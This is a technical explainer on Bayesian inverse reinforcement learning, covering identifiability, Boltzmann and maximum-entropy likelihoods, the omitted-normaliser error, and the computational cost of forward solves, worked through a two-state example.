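# Why the likelihood in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is hard to compute, and how density estimation gets around it

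## Inferring a reward function from behaviour: the problem and a two-state example

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, assuming that the agent pursues that reward with reasonable competence. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. By then, economists had spent more than a decade on a closely related problem, estimating "dynamic discrete choice" models. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how the two fields arrived at much the same equations.

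Inferring a reward function from behaviour is useful because rewards are hard to write down. Many people can show how to scramble an egg well or drive pleasantly, but nobody has a formula for what makes the result good. The largest real-world application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

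Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in their 2007 paper of the same name. The method infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best-fitting one. Computing that distribution requires knowing how probable the observed behaviour would be under each candidate reward. Finding this probability usually means solving a planning problem, which causes most of the computational difficulty in the field.

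### States, rewards and Q-values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent collects a reward at every step, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

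Ramachandran and Amir attach rewards to states alone, because there is usually little information about the value of individual actions and they want to avoid overfitting. Others let the reward depend on the action as well. The choice affects how much an observer can learn.

A policy is a rule for acting: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The optimal Q-value, Q*(s,a;R), is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on, when the reward function is R. The best Q-value available in a state is the state's optimal value, V*(s). With rewards on states, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

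Q*(s,a;R) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′;R)

In words, the value of an action is the reward now plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, assuming the best choice there. Q* appears on both sides of the equation, so we can't just read it off. But for a finite problem the equation has exactly one solution, and as Rawat and Rust explain, we can converge to it by starting with a guess and repeatedly substituting the latest estimate into the right-hand side. Computing Q* for a given reward function is called a forward solve.

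Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function R from behaviour. The observer knows the states, the actions, the discount factor and usually the transition probabilities, but not R. The observer also has demonstrations, which are observed state-action pairs from a demonstrator (many papers say "expert"), and must assume something about how the demonstrator's choices depend on R. The demonstrator might always take the best action, or might make mistakes but make worse ones less often. The Boltzmann likelihood is based on the second assumption.

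### A world with two states

The example world has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Transitions are deterministic. Stay keeps the agent where it is, and move takes it to the other state. The agent receives the reward of its current state, r_A or r_B, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose r_A = 0 and r_B = 1. An agent in B should stay there, which earns 1 at every step, so V*(B) = 10. An agent in A should move to B. It earns nothing on the first step, so V*(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The four Q-values follow from the Bellman equation.

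| State | Action | Next state | Optimal Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| A | move | B | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| B | stay | B | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| B | move | A | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |

In A, moving beats staying by 0.9. In B, staying beats moving, also by 0.9. The match is no accident of these numbers. From either state the agent can reach A or B in one step, so for any rewards

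V*(s) = r_s + 0.9 × max(V*(A), V*(B)).

The last term is the same for both states, so subtracting one equation from the other gives V*(B) − V*(A) = r_B − r_A. We call this difference d. The two actions in a state bring the same immediate reward and differ only in where they lead, so in both states the value of the action leading to B is 0.9 × d higher than that of the action leading to A. If d is negative, the action leading to A is better.

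### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

So we can learn only d about the rewards from behaviour in this world. If r_A = 5 and r_B = 6, every entry in the table rises by 50, but the gaps stay at 0.9. A demonstrator who chooses by comparing Q-values behaves the same way with either set of rewards, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two.

Even d may be impossible to determine from behaviour. If the demonstrator never errs, an observer who sees it head for B learns only that d is not negative, and cannot tell d = 0.01 from d = 100. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, and their frequency depends on how much reward they lose, the observer can use that frequency to learn about the size of d. This requires knowing how error-prone the demonstrator is in general. If d = 0, both actions are equally good everywhere and any behaviour is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability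 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists such constant rewards as one source of unidentifiability, along with rescaling and behaviour that is optimal under two quite different rewards.

Larger problems leave more of the reward undetermined. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a counting argument for agents that randomise their choices because they maximise reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on both is a table of n × k numbers. The policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one. So n numbers remain free even if the observer knows the policy perfectly. In the two-state world, a reward that also depended on the action would have four unknowns, two of them free. A reward that depends only on the state has two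 unknowns and one free number, the common constant.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterises exactly which rewards are indistinguishable under the Boltzmann model. Two operations change the reward without changing the behaviour. The main one is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ(s) can be any number chosen for each state. Along any path, the added terms cancel from one step to the next once discounted, so the total reward from a given starting state changes by the same amount whatever the agent does. The other operation shifts reward among the possible next states without changing each action's expected reward.

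Applying this to the two-state world with r_A = 0 and r_B = 1, using the optimal values 9 and 10 as the potential, gives a new reward table. Staying in A and moving out of B each get a reward of −0.9, and the other two actions get 0. The gap between the actions is still 0.9 in both states. An observer who allows action-dependent rewards therefore cannot tell whether B gives a reward of 1 per step or these two actions are each penalised by 0.9.

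Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards which produce the same Boltzmann policy also rank all policies in the same order, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. An observer who wants a machine to do the same job in the same environment can therefore use any of these rewards. The guarantee no longer holds if the transitions change. It also fails if the discount factor changes, in any environment where actions affect the next state.

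In the two-state world, the two reward tables predict identical behaviour until the effects of the actions change. Suppose a fault swaps the effects of the two actions in A, so that "stay" leads to B and "move" leaves the agent in A. Under the original reward, an agent in A should now choose "stay", for a value of 9. The new table penalises "stay" in A by 0.9, so an agent planning with it chooses "move" forever and earns 0.

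The common constant is a smaller problem. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that two reward functions on states lead to the same optimal policies in every task exactly when they differ by a constant. We can therefore fix r_A at 0 without losing anything important and treat d as the only unknown.

### Why a distribution, and what goes into it

One response to the ambiguity is to choose a reward using a tie-breaking rule. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) names maximum margin and maximum entropy as the best-known rules. Maximum margin picks a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Maximum entropy keeps the predicted behaviour as random as the data allow. Both give the user a single reward, with no indication of how many others would explain the behaviour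 equally well.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that several rewards can fit the behaviour equally well even with unlimited data, and that real data are limited, which adds further uncertainty. Ramachandran and Amir make a similar case with a four-state problem in which the demonstrator keeps returning to a state that leads at random to itself or to either of two others. Any one of those three states might be what attracts the demonstrator.

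Bayes' theorem gives a way of keeping all the candidates in play, each with a weight:

p(R|D) = p(D|R) × p(R) / p(D)

Here D stands for the demonstrations. The prior, p(R), is the observer's probability distribution over reward functions before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood, p(D|R), is the probability of the demonstrations if R were the true reward. The posterior, p(R|D), is the observer's distribution over reward functions after seeing the demonstrations. The denominator, p(D), is the probability of the demonstrations averaged over the prior, and it makes the posterior sum to one.

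When the demonstrations cannot distinguish between two rewards, their relative probability is the same in the posterior as in the prior. The prior therefore matters however much data there is, and a neutral one is hard to choose. A common prior makes every reward value between −1 and 1 equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that it favours some policies over others before any data arrive.

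The effect is extreme in the two-state world, which has four deterministic policies: head for B, head for A, always stay, and always move. A uniform prior on r_A and r_B gives probability one half to rewards that favour B and one half to rewards that favour A. "Always stay" and "always move" are optimal only when d is exactly 0, so the prior gives them zero probability of being optimal, even though it is uniform over rewards.

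An agent can make a better decision by using the whole posterior distribution than by using only the most probable reward. Suppose the posterior in the two-state world gives probability 0.6 to d = 1 and 0.4 to d = −3. An agent in A that plans with the most probable reward goes to B. Compared with staying in A, this gains 9 if d = 1 and loses 27 if d = −3, so on average it loses 5.4. The average of d is −0.6, and an agent that plans with this average correctly stays in A.

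Ramachandran and Amir prove the general version: the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss. A single reward is therefore enough for that purpose, though finding the mean requires the posterior. A user who wants to avoid the worst outcomes, or to decide which demonstration to request next, also needs the posterior's spread.

### Sampling and fitting a posterior

The denominator p(D) is a sum or integral over every possible reward function, so it is infeasible to compute in all but small problems. Two families of methods avoid computing it.

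Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, draws samples from the posterior by a random walk. The walk starts at some reward R, proposes a nearby reward R′, and compares the posterior densities of the two. In the simplest version, where a step from R to R′ is as likely a proposal as the reverse, the walk moves to R′ with probability

min{1, p(R′|D) / p(R|D)}

and otherwise stays at R and counts it again. Over a long run the rewards it visits occur in proportion to their posterior probability, so their average estimates the posterior mean and their scatter shows the uncertainty.

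The method needs only the ratio of two posterior densities. Since p(D) is the same for both rewards, it cancels, and the product of likelihood and prior is enough. If that product is 0.02 at d = 1 and 0.01 at a proposed d = 0.5, the walk accepts the proposal with probability 1/2, whatever the value of p(D). The likelihood depends on the reward, so it does not cancel.

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The user picks a convenient family of distributions, such as bell curves over d with an adjustable centre and width, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions coincide. Computing it directly requires knowing the posterior, so the user instead maximises the evidence lower bound. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) explains that the bound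 and the divergence add up to log p(D), which is fixed, so maximising the bound minimises the divergence.

According to *Variational Inference* (2016), a review for statisticians, the approach tends to be faster than MCMC and to handle large data sets better, but its statistical properties are less well understood. Its accuracy is also limited by the chosen family of distributions. Even the best-fitting single bell curve is a poor match for the two-peaked posterior in the previous example, whereas MCMC can in principle reproduce both peaks if it runs for long enough. In their standard form, both methods need the likelihood at many different rewards.

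## Writing down the likelihood: optimal and soft-optimal behaviour

Before computing a likelihood, the observer has to decide how probable each action would be if a given reward were the true one. Skalse and Abate count three models of this as standard: strictly optimal, Boltzmann and soft-optimal behaviour. An older model, related to the third, assigns probabilities to whole trajectories instead of single actions. The four models differ in how they treat mistakes and in the set over which probabilities must sum to one. The second difference matters a good deal.

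### Strictly optimal behaviour

An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher Q*. A demonstrator who mixes several optimal actions in any proportion is still behaving optimally, so the assumption gives no definite probabilities until we add a rule for ties. The simplest rule splits the probability equally:

p(a|s,R) = 1/m if a is one of the m optimal actions in s under R, and 0 otherwise.

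The action probabilities in each state sum to one, and there is no α because the demonstrator never errs. The likelihood of the demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over the observed state-action pairs, so a single action that is suboptimal under the reward makes the likelihood zero, however well the reward explains the other actions.

Suppose we watch ten choices in the two-state world. If all ten lead to B, the posterior is the prior restricted to positive d. If eight lead to B and two lead to A, the choices of A rule out every positive d and the choices of B rule out every negative d. That leaves only d = 0, where the likelihood is 0.5^10. But a continuous prior assigns zero probability to d = 0, so p(D) is zero and Bayes' theorem doesn't yield a posterior.

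Ramachandran and Amir state that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's (2000) algorithm returns the most probable reward under the Bayesian model, given a prior that favours rewards near zero. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted most of the other early algorithms into the same scheme. But the optimal-behaviour model is too brittle for real data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that it is not robust to any misspecification of the demonstrator's behaviour, while the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds and the soft-optimal model lies somewhere between.

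### The Boltzmann likelihood

In the Boltzmann model every action has some probability, and better actions are exponentially more probable. Most papers now write it as

p(a|s,R) = exp(α Q*(s,a;R)) / Σ_b exp(α Q*(s,b;R)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all actions b available in state s. With continuous actions it becomes an integral. This function is known as a softmax. Multiplying it over the observed pairs gives the likelihood of the demonstrations, on the assumption that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time and each choice depends only on the current state.

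The inverse temperature α sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At α = 0 all actions are equally probable, and as α grows the model approaches strict optimality with ties split equally. In between, an action whose Q-value is 1 below the best is less probable by a factor of e^α. The symbol varies between papers. Brown and Niekum (2017) use c in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and describe it as confidence in the demonstrator's optimality.

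Since α only multiplies Q*, and Q* scales with the reward, doubling every reward and halving α leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Behaviour in one environment therefore can't determine both α and the scale of the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir treat α as fixed, although they note that strictly the probabilities should be conditioned on it.

The two-state world gives a likelihood we can write down exactly. With two actions, the softmax depends only on the difference between their Q-values, which is 0.9d in favour of the action leading to B. So in either state

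p(towards B|s,R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9 α d)) = sigmoid(0.9 α d).

With α = 1 and d = 1 this is 0.711. A demonstrator for whom B is worth 1 more per step still goes the wrong way 29% of the time. If k out of n observed choices lead to B, the likelihood is

p(D|R) = sigmoid(0.9 α d)^k × (1 − sigmoid(0.9 α d))^(n−k).

For eight choices out of ten and α = 1, the values are as follows.

| d | Probability of heading for B | Likelihood of 8 out of 10 | Relative to the peak |
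|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.289 | 0.000025 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.00098 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.711 | 0.0055 | 0.81 |
| 1.54 | 0.800 | 0.0067 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.0024 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.989 | 0.00011 | 0.02 |

The likelihood peaks where the predicted frequency matches the observed one. Solving sigmoid(0.9d) = 0.8 gives d = ln(4)/0.9 = 1.54. The two choices that ruled out every positive d under strict optimality now limit how large d can plausibly be. With a flat prior, an MCMC walk at d = 1 accepts a proposed move to d = 0 with probability 0.00098/0.0055, or about 0.18.

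The location of the peak depends on α. For the same ten choices, an observer who assumes α = 2 puts it at d = 0.77, and one who assumes α = 0.5 puts it at d = 3.08. If all ten choices lead to B, there is no peak because the likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as d grows, and only the prior keeps the estimate finite.

### Soft-optimal behaviour

The Boltzmann likelihood contains a slight oddity. Q* is the value of an action followed by perfect play, but the demonstrator in the model goes on making mistakes. The soft-optimal model removes the mismatch by treating the randomness as part of what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. The demonstrator maximises the expected value of

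Σ_t γ^t [R(s_t) + (1/α) H(π(·|s_t))],

where H is the entropy of the action probabilities in the current state: zero if one action is certain, and log k if all k actions are equally probable. The solution is again a softmax over the actions in each state,

p(a|s,R) = exp(α Q_soft(s,a;R)) / Σ_b exp(α Q_soft(s,b;R)),

but the Q-values inside it now satisfy a soft Bellman equation:

Q_soft(s,a;R) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) × (1/α) log Σ_a′ exp(α Q_soft(s′,a′;R))

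A log-sum-exp replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. It is never below the largest Q-value in the next state and never more than (log k)/α above it, so it approaches the maximum as α grows. α affects both the choice between actions and the values themselves. In Skalse and Abate's version of these formulas, α is the weight on the entropy, which is one divided by the α used here.

Skalse and Abate note that the soft equation also has exactly one solution, which repeated substitution will find. So the soft model still needs a separate forward solve for every candidate reward.

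One argument for using it to model people is that someone with limited abilities will avoid plans that are sensitive to mistakes. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who chooses a direct train instead of a slightly faster route that goes wrong if a connection fails.

In the two-state world the soft model and the Boltzmann model happen to agree exactly. Writing V_soft(s) for the log-sum-exp value of a state, we have

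V_soft(s) = r_s + (1/α) log[exp(0.9 α V_soft(A)) + exp(0.9 α V_soft(B))].

The last term is the same for both states, as it was with the maximum, so their values still differ by d and the gap between the actions is still 0.9d. The values themselves are higher because the demonstrator also collects the entropy bonus. With r_A = 0, r_B = 1 and α = 1, they are 12.4 and 13.4 instead of 9 and 10.

The agreement between the two models depends on A and B offering the same choices. Suppose B has a third action, "wait", that does exactly what "stay" does, and A and B have equal rewards. Under the Boltzmann model, a demonstrator in A is indifferent and moves to B half the time. Under the soft model with α = 1, it moves to B about 60% of the time, because a state with more actions allows more entropy. An observer who assumed the Boltzmann model would mistake that 60% for a preference for B.

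### Maximum entropy over whole trajectories

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, skip the individual choice and give each whole trajectory τ a probability that rises exponentially with its total reward G(τ;R). In a deterministic world,

p(τ|R) = exp(α G(τ;R)) / Z(R), with Z(R) = Σ_τ′ exp(α G(τ′;R)).

The sum runs over every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken. Ziebart and colleagues don't use a separate α, so the scale of the reward determines how strongly the demonstrator favours high-reward trajectories.

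Their example shows how this differs from the Boltzmann model. A driver can choose among three equally good routes. Route 3 branches off at the start, while routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch and split later. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model splits the probability equally at each junction, so route 3 gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The soft Bellman equation without discounting gives the same probabilities as the trajectory model here. Having two equally good continuations adds (log 2)/α to the value of the shared stretch, which makes it twice as probable as route 3.

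Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The most probable route under the trajectory model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann model. The average log probability of the recorded routes was −6.85 under the trajectory model and −7.91 under the Boltzmann model. Both gains were modest but statistically significant. To save time, the researchers summed over a smaller class of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones, so Z(R) still depends on which alternatives they chose to count.

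In the two-state world, the number of trajectories doubles with each step and exceeds a million after 20 steps. A recursion backwards from the end can compute the sum state by state, without listing every trajectory. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published recursions gave only approximate gradients for learning, and supplied an exact version. Ziebart confirmed their finding to them. No such recursion is generally available for continuous trajectories, so one common approach is to estimate the sum by sampling.

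In this model, discounting makes the demonstrator's predicted choices more random over time, because later rewards count for less while randomness counts equally at every step. In the two-state world every sequence of states is possible, so the sum over trajectories factorises into one term per step, and the probability that the demonstrator's t-th move leads to B is sigmoid(α γ^t d). With d = 1 and α = 1, this is 0.711 for the first move, the same as in the other two models, but it falls to 0.692 for the second and 0.586 for the tenth, and continues towards one half. Snoswell and colleagues describe the model as a non-stationary policy, one that can change from step to step, and count this as extra flexibility. An observer who believes the demonstrator behaves the same way throughout should prefer the soft-optimal model, which discounts the entropy along with the reward.

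Random transitions need another change to the formula. Each trajectory's weight is multiplied by q(τ), the probability of its starting state times the probabilities of its transitions:

p(τ|R) = q(τ) exp(α G(τ;R)) / Z(R), with Z(R) = Σ_τ′ q(τ′) exp(α G(τ′;R))

Ziebart and colleagues derived this as an approximation, assuming that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues derive it exactly, as the distribution closest to q that matches the average features of the demonstrations. But the resulting demonstrator is risk-seeking. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. With α = 1, the safe action has weight e = 2.72 and the gamble has weight (1 + e²)/2 = 4.19, so the model predicts the gamble 61% of the time. The Boltzmann and soft-optimal models average over outcomes before taking the exponential,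 so both predict 50%.

### What happens if the normaliser is dropped

All four models divide by something to make the probabilities sum to one, and in each of them this normaliser depends on the reward. Ramachandran and Amir's paper is easy to misread on this point, and its notation invites a serious error. They write the probability of one observed pair as

p((s_i,a_i)|R) = (1/Z_i) exp(α Q*(s_i,a_i;R))

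and the likelihood of all the demonstrations as (1/Z) exp(α Σ_i Q*(s_i,a_i;R)), where they call Z "the appropriate normalizing constant". They don't say what Z sums over or mention that it depends on R. When they apply Bayes' theorem, Z and p(D) merge into a new constant Z′. They remark that Z′ is hard to compute but that their sampler doesn't need it.

p(D) cancels in the MCMC acceptance ratio because it is the same for every reward. Z depends on the reward, so the acceptance ratio for a move from R to R′ still contains the factor Z(R)/Z(R′). Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2012) describe the general problem in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, which arises when the normaliser depends on the unknown parameter. They suggest calling such a normaliser a partition function because the word "constant" causes confusion.

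Ramachandran and Amir's omission also affects their proof that the random walk converges quickly. They set aside "the normalizing constant" and use α Σ_i Q* alone as the log posterior under a uniform prior, so the proof as written concerns the unnormalised formula. In describing their experiments, they also refer to the formula with a constant Z′, but they don't say whether their code computed a normaliser for each reward.

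Adding c to both rewards in the two-state world raises every Q* by c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c, which multiplies exp(α Q*) by exp(10αc) for each observation. With α = 1, raising both rewards by 0.1 makes ten observations look 22,000 times more probable, although behaviour does not change. In the softmax, this factor cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator.

Fixing r_A = 0, so that only d is left, doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the demonstrator stays in A ten times running, which is good evidence that d is negative. If d = 1, then Q*(A,stay) = 8.1, because an agent that spends a step in A can still move to B afterwards and collect its reward. If d = −1, then Q*(A,stay) = 0. The unnormalised likelihood therefore favours d = 1 by a factor of e^81, even though the demonstrator never goes to B. The softmax favours d = −1 by a factor of e^9, or about 8,100.

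*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) gives a robotics example of the same failure. A person shows a robot arm the angle at which to hold a cup, and the robot has to decide between two reward functions, one favouring horizontal and one favouring vertical. Every angle scores higher under the vertical reward than any angle does under the horizontal one. A robot that ignores the normaliser therefore infers the vertical reward whatever the person demonstrates, and becomes more confident as α rises. In the paper's simulations of three manipulation tasks, each with 100 simulated people, ignoring the normaliser gave the largest errors throughout.

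*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes the normaliser as calibrating the inference so that it doesn't favour rewards that simply give every trajectory a high score. Dropping the normaliser is safe only if it takes the same value for every candidate reward. Hoegerman and Losey prove that for rewards linear in some features, with weights of fixed length, this requires the possible feature totals to form a sphere centred on zero, a condition few real tasks will satisfy.

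Dropping the normaliser also gains nothing in the Boltzmann model with a handful of actions, because the forward solve has already produced all the Q-values in the state and the normaliser is a sum of a few exponentials. Later papers mostly include it. Brown and Niekum write the sum over actions explicitly while crediting the likelihood to Ramachandran and Amir. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also writes it explicitly, although Hoegerman and Losey list that paper among methods that do not explicitly account for the normaliser. It is worth checking what an implementation divides by before reusing it.

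### Actions given states, or states and actions together

Ramachandran and Amir's notation hides another choice. They write the probability of a pair, p((s,a)|R), but the softmax over actions gives the probability of an action once the state is known, p(a|s,R). The two are related by

p(s,a|R) = p(s|R) × p(a|s,R),

and p(s|R), the probability of finding the demonstrator in state s, depends on where it starts and how the world moves as well as on what it wants.

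If Z_i is a sum over all state-action pairs, the formula defines a joint distribution, but that distribution doesn't describe where a demonstrator would actually be. The table compares it with two ways of observing a Boltzmann demonstrator in the two-state world, with r_A = 0, r_B = 1 and α = 1. In the first, we observe the demonstrator at a random moment long after it started. In the second, we place it in A and record a single choice.

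| State and action | Softmax over all pairs | Random moment, long run | One choice from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.078 | 0.084 | 0.289 |
| A, move | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.711 |
| B, stay | 0.520 | 0.505 | 0 |
| B, move | 0.211 | 0.205 | 0 |

The last two columns have the same demonstrator and the same reward, and differ only in how we collected the data. The first column is close to the long-run figures here, but it does not depend on the starting point.

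When the observer sees an unbroken trajectory, it needs only the conditional probabilities of actions given states. Bajgar and colleagues show that the full likelihood multiplies these by the transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), which cancel in the posterior because they are the same for every reward. The starting-state probability also cancels if it doesn't depend on the reward. The states a demonstrator visits are therefore informative about its reward only through the actions that led to them.

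Treating the pairs of a trajectory as independent draws from the joint distribution therefore counts evidence twice. In the two-state world, a choice that leads to B appears once as an action and again as the state in the next pair. With ten consecutive pairs, nine of the ten choices are counted twice. In the earlier example of eight choices out of ten, the likelihood of d = 0 relative to the peak would drop from 0.15 to about 0.02, and the posterior would be much narrower than the data justify.

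The joint distribution is the right one for isolated snapshots, where the observer doesn't know how the demonstrator came to be in a state. Finding the demonstrator in B is then itself evidence about R. But p(s|R) has to reflect how the snapshots were collected, so the observer has to know this.

The distinction matters when an observer estimates the likelihood from examples. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) writes the Q-based likelihood as p(s,a|R), proportional to exp(α Q*) with no stated normaliser, and then replaces it with an estimate of the joint density of states and actions in demonstrations whose rewards are known. This estimate sums to one over state-action pairs, but it also depends on where the demonstrators started. If those who preferred A all began in A, and those who preferred B all began in B, a starting point will count as evidence of preference. When there are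 few actions, an observer can remove this effect by dividing each pair's estimated density by the sum of the densities for all actions in that state, which gives an estimate of p(a|s,R).

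## What exact evaluation costs, and when it becomes impossible

Papers often call the posterior in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning "intractable" without distinguishing between three calculations: the evidence p(D), the normaliser over actions, and the forward solve. In a small finite world with known transitions, we can compute the likelihood of any reward exactly. This takes a lot of computation because every candidate reward needs its own forward solve, and an MCMC run may try a million candidates. Exact evaluation becomes infeasible when the states are continuous or too numerous to list, or when the transitions are unknown.

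### Three calculations behind one word

The evidence, p(D), is the average of the likelihood over all possible rewards. In the two-state world, only d matters, so we can compute the average by adding up the likelihood at a few hundred values of d. With a separate reward for each of 144 states, a grid with ten values per state has 10^144 points, which is too many to sum over. MCMC avoids this sum because p(D) cancels in the acceptance ratio.

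The normaliser over actions doesn't cancel, but it takes little computation when there are few actions. For 50 observed choices among four actions, it takes 200 exponentials once we have the Q-values. If the actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the sum becomes an integral. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) approximate it with a set of sampled actions, and warn that simple versions break down when actions have many dimensions. Trying every combination of ten torques for each of seven joints means evaluating ten million actions for every observed state.

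Murray and colleagues call a posterior "doubly intractable" when an exact answer would take infinitely many MCMC steps and each step requires an infeasible calculation. A finite problem with known transitions doesn't qualify, because each step is slow but feasible. Statisticians can sometimes avoid computing an unknown normaliser by drawing exact samples from the model. That would still require the forward solve here, because simulating a demonstrator with a given reward requires knowing its policy.

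### Counting the operations

The simplest forward solve is value iteration, which repeatedly substitutes the current Q-values into the Bellman equation. Each sweep updates the Q-value of every state-action pair by summing over possible next states. With |A| actions and |S| states, a sweep therefore takes about |A| × |S|² operations, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, or fewer if each action can lead to only a few states.

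On a 12 × 12 grid with 144 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, one sweep takes 4 × 144² = 82,944 operations. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most 0.95, so 180 sweeps cut the starting error by a factor of about ten thousand (0.95^180 ≈ 10^−4). One solve therefore takes about 15 million operations. A run with a million proposals takes 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or roughly four hours at a billion operations per second. The 200 exponentials per proposal add almost nothing to this total.

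The same calculation for other cases shows what drives the cost:

| States | Actions | Discount factor | Sweeps | Operations per solve | Operations for a million proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 88 | 704 | 7 × 10^8 |
| 144 | 4 | 0.95 | 180 | 15 million | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| 144 | 4 | 0.99 | 917 | 76 million | 7.6 × 10^13 |
| 576 | 4 | 0.95 | 180 | 239 million | 2.4 × 10^14 |

Doubling the side of the grid multiplies the number of operations by 16. The solve also takes more operations when the demonstrator is more patient, because rewards further ahead affect its choices. This count applies when any action can lead to any state. If each action can lead to only four neighbouring cells, the 144-state solve takes about 415,000 operations, 36 times fewer.

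The 10^−4 is a fraction of the starting error. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, values can be as large as 20, so a solve that starts from zero can be off by 0.002. With α = 1, that can change the log probability of one observed choice by up to 0.004, and the log-likelihood of 50 choices by up to 0.2. The actual effect is usually smaller, because any error common to all actions in a state cancels in the softmax, but more demonstrations still require more accurate solves.

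The main alternative is policy iteration. It starts with any policy, finds that policy's values by solving a system of linear equations, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Each round takes about |S|³ operations to solve the equations and |A| × |S|² to improve the policy (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013, *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*). In the 144-state grid, that is about 3 million operations per round, so policy iteration takes fewer operations than 180 sweeps if it finishes within four rounds.

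Littman and colleagues also explain that linear programming can solve any finite Markov decision process in polynomial time, although the algorithms with that guarantee run very slowly in practice. A single forward solve is therefore tractable in the complexity-theoretic sense. The difficulty comes from repeating the solve and from how quickly the number of states grows in realistic problems.

### How PolicyWalk reuses the previous policy

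Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, avoids part of this cost by keeping track of the optimal policy as the reward changes. Ramachandran and Amir give the procedure as follows, in slightly different notation:

1. Pick a random reward vector R from a grid with spacing δ, and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration.
2. Propose a neighbouring grid point R′, which changes one state's reward by δ.
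3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the new reward R′.
4. If another action beats π's choice in any state, π is no longer optimal. Run policy iteration again, starting from π, to find the new optimal policy π′. Otherwise, keep π.
5. Move to R′, along with its optimal policy, with probability min{1, p(R′|D)/p(R|D)}. Otherwise stay at R.
6. Return to step 2.

Step 3 is cheap because a fixed policy's values are linear in the rewards:

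V^π = (I − γT^π)^(−1) R

Here T^π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π, and I is the identity matrix. When one state's reward changes by δ, the values change by δ times that state's column of the inverse matrix. In the 144-state grid, a program that stores the inverse can update every value with 144 multiplications. Computing the Q-values and checking that π is still optimal then takes as much work as one sweep of value iteration, or 1/180 of the work of a full solve.

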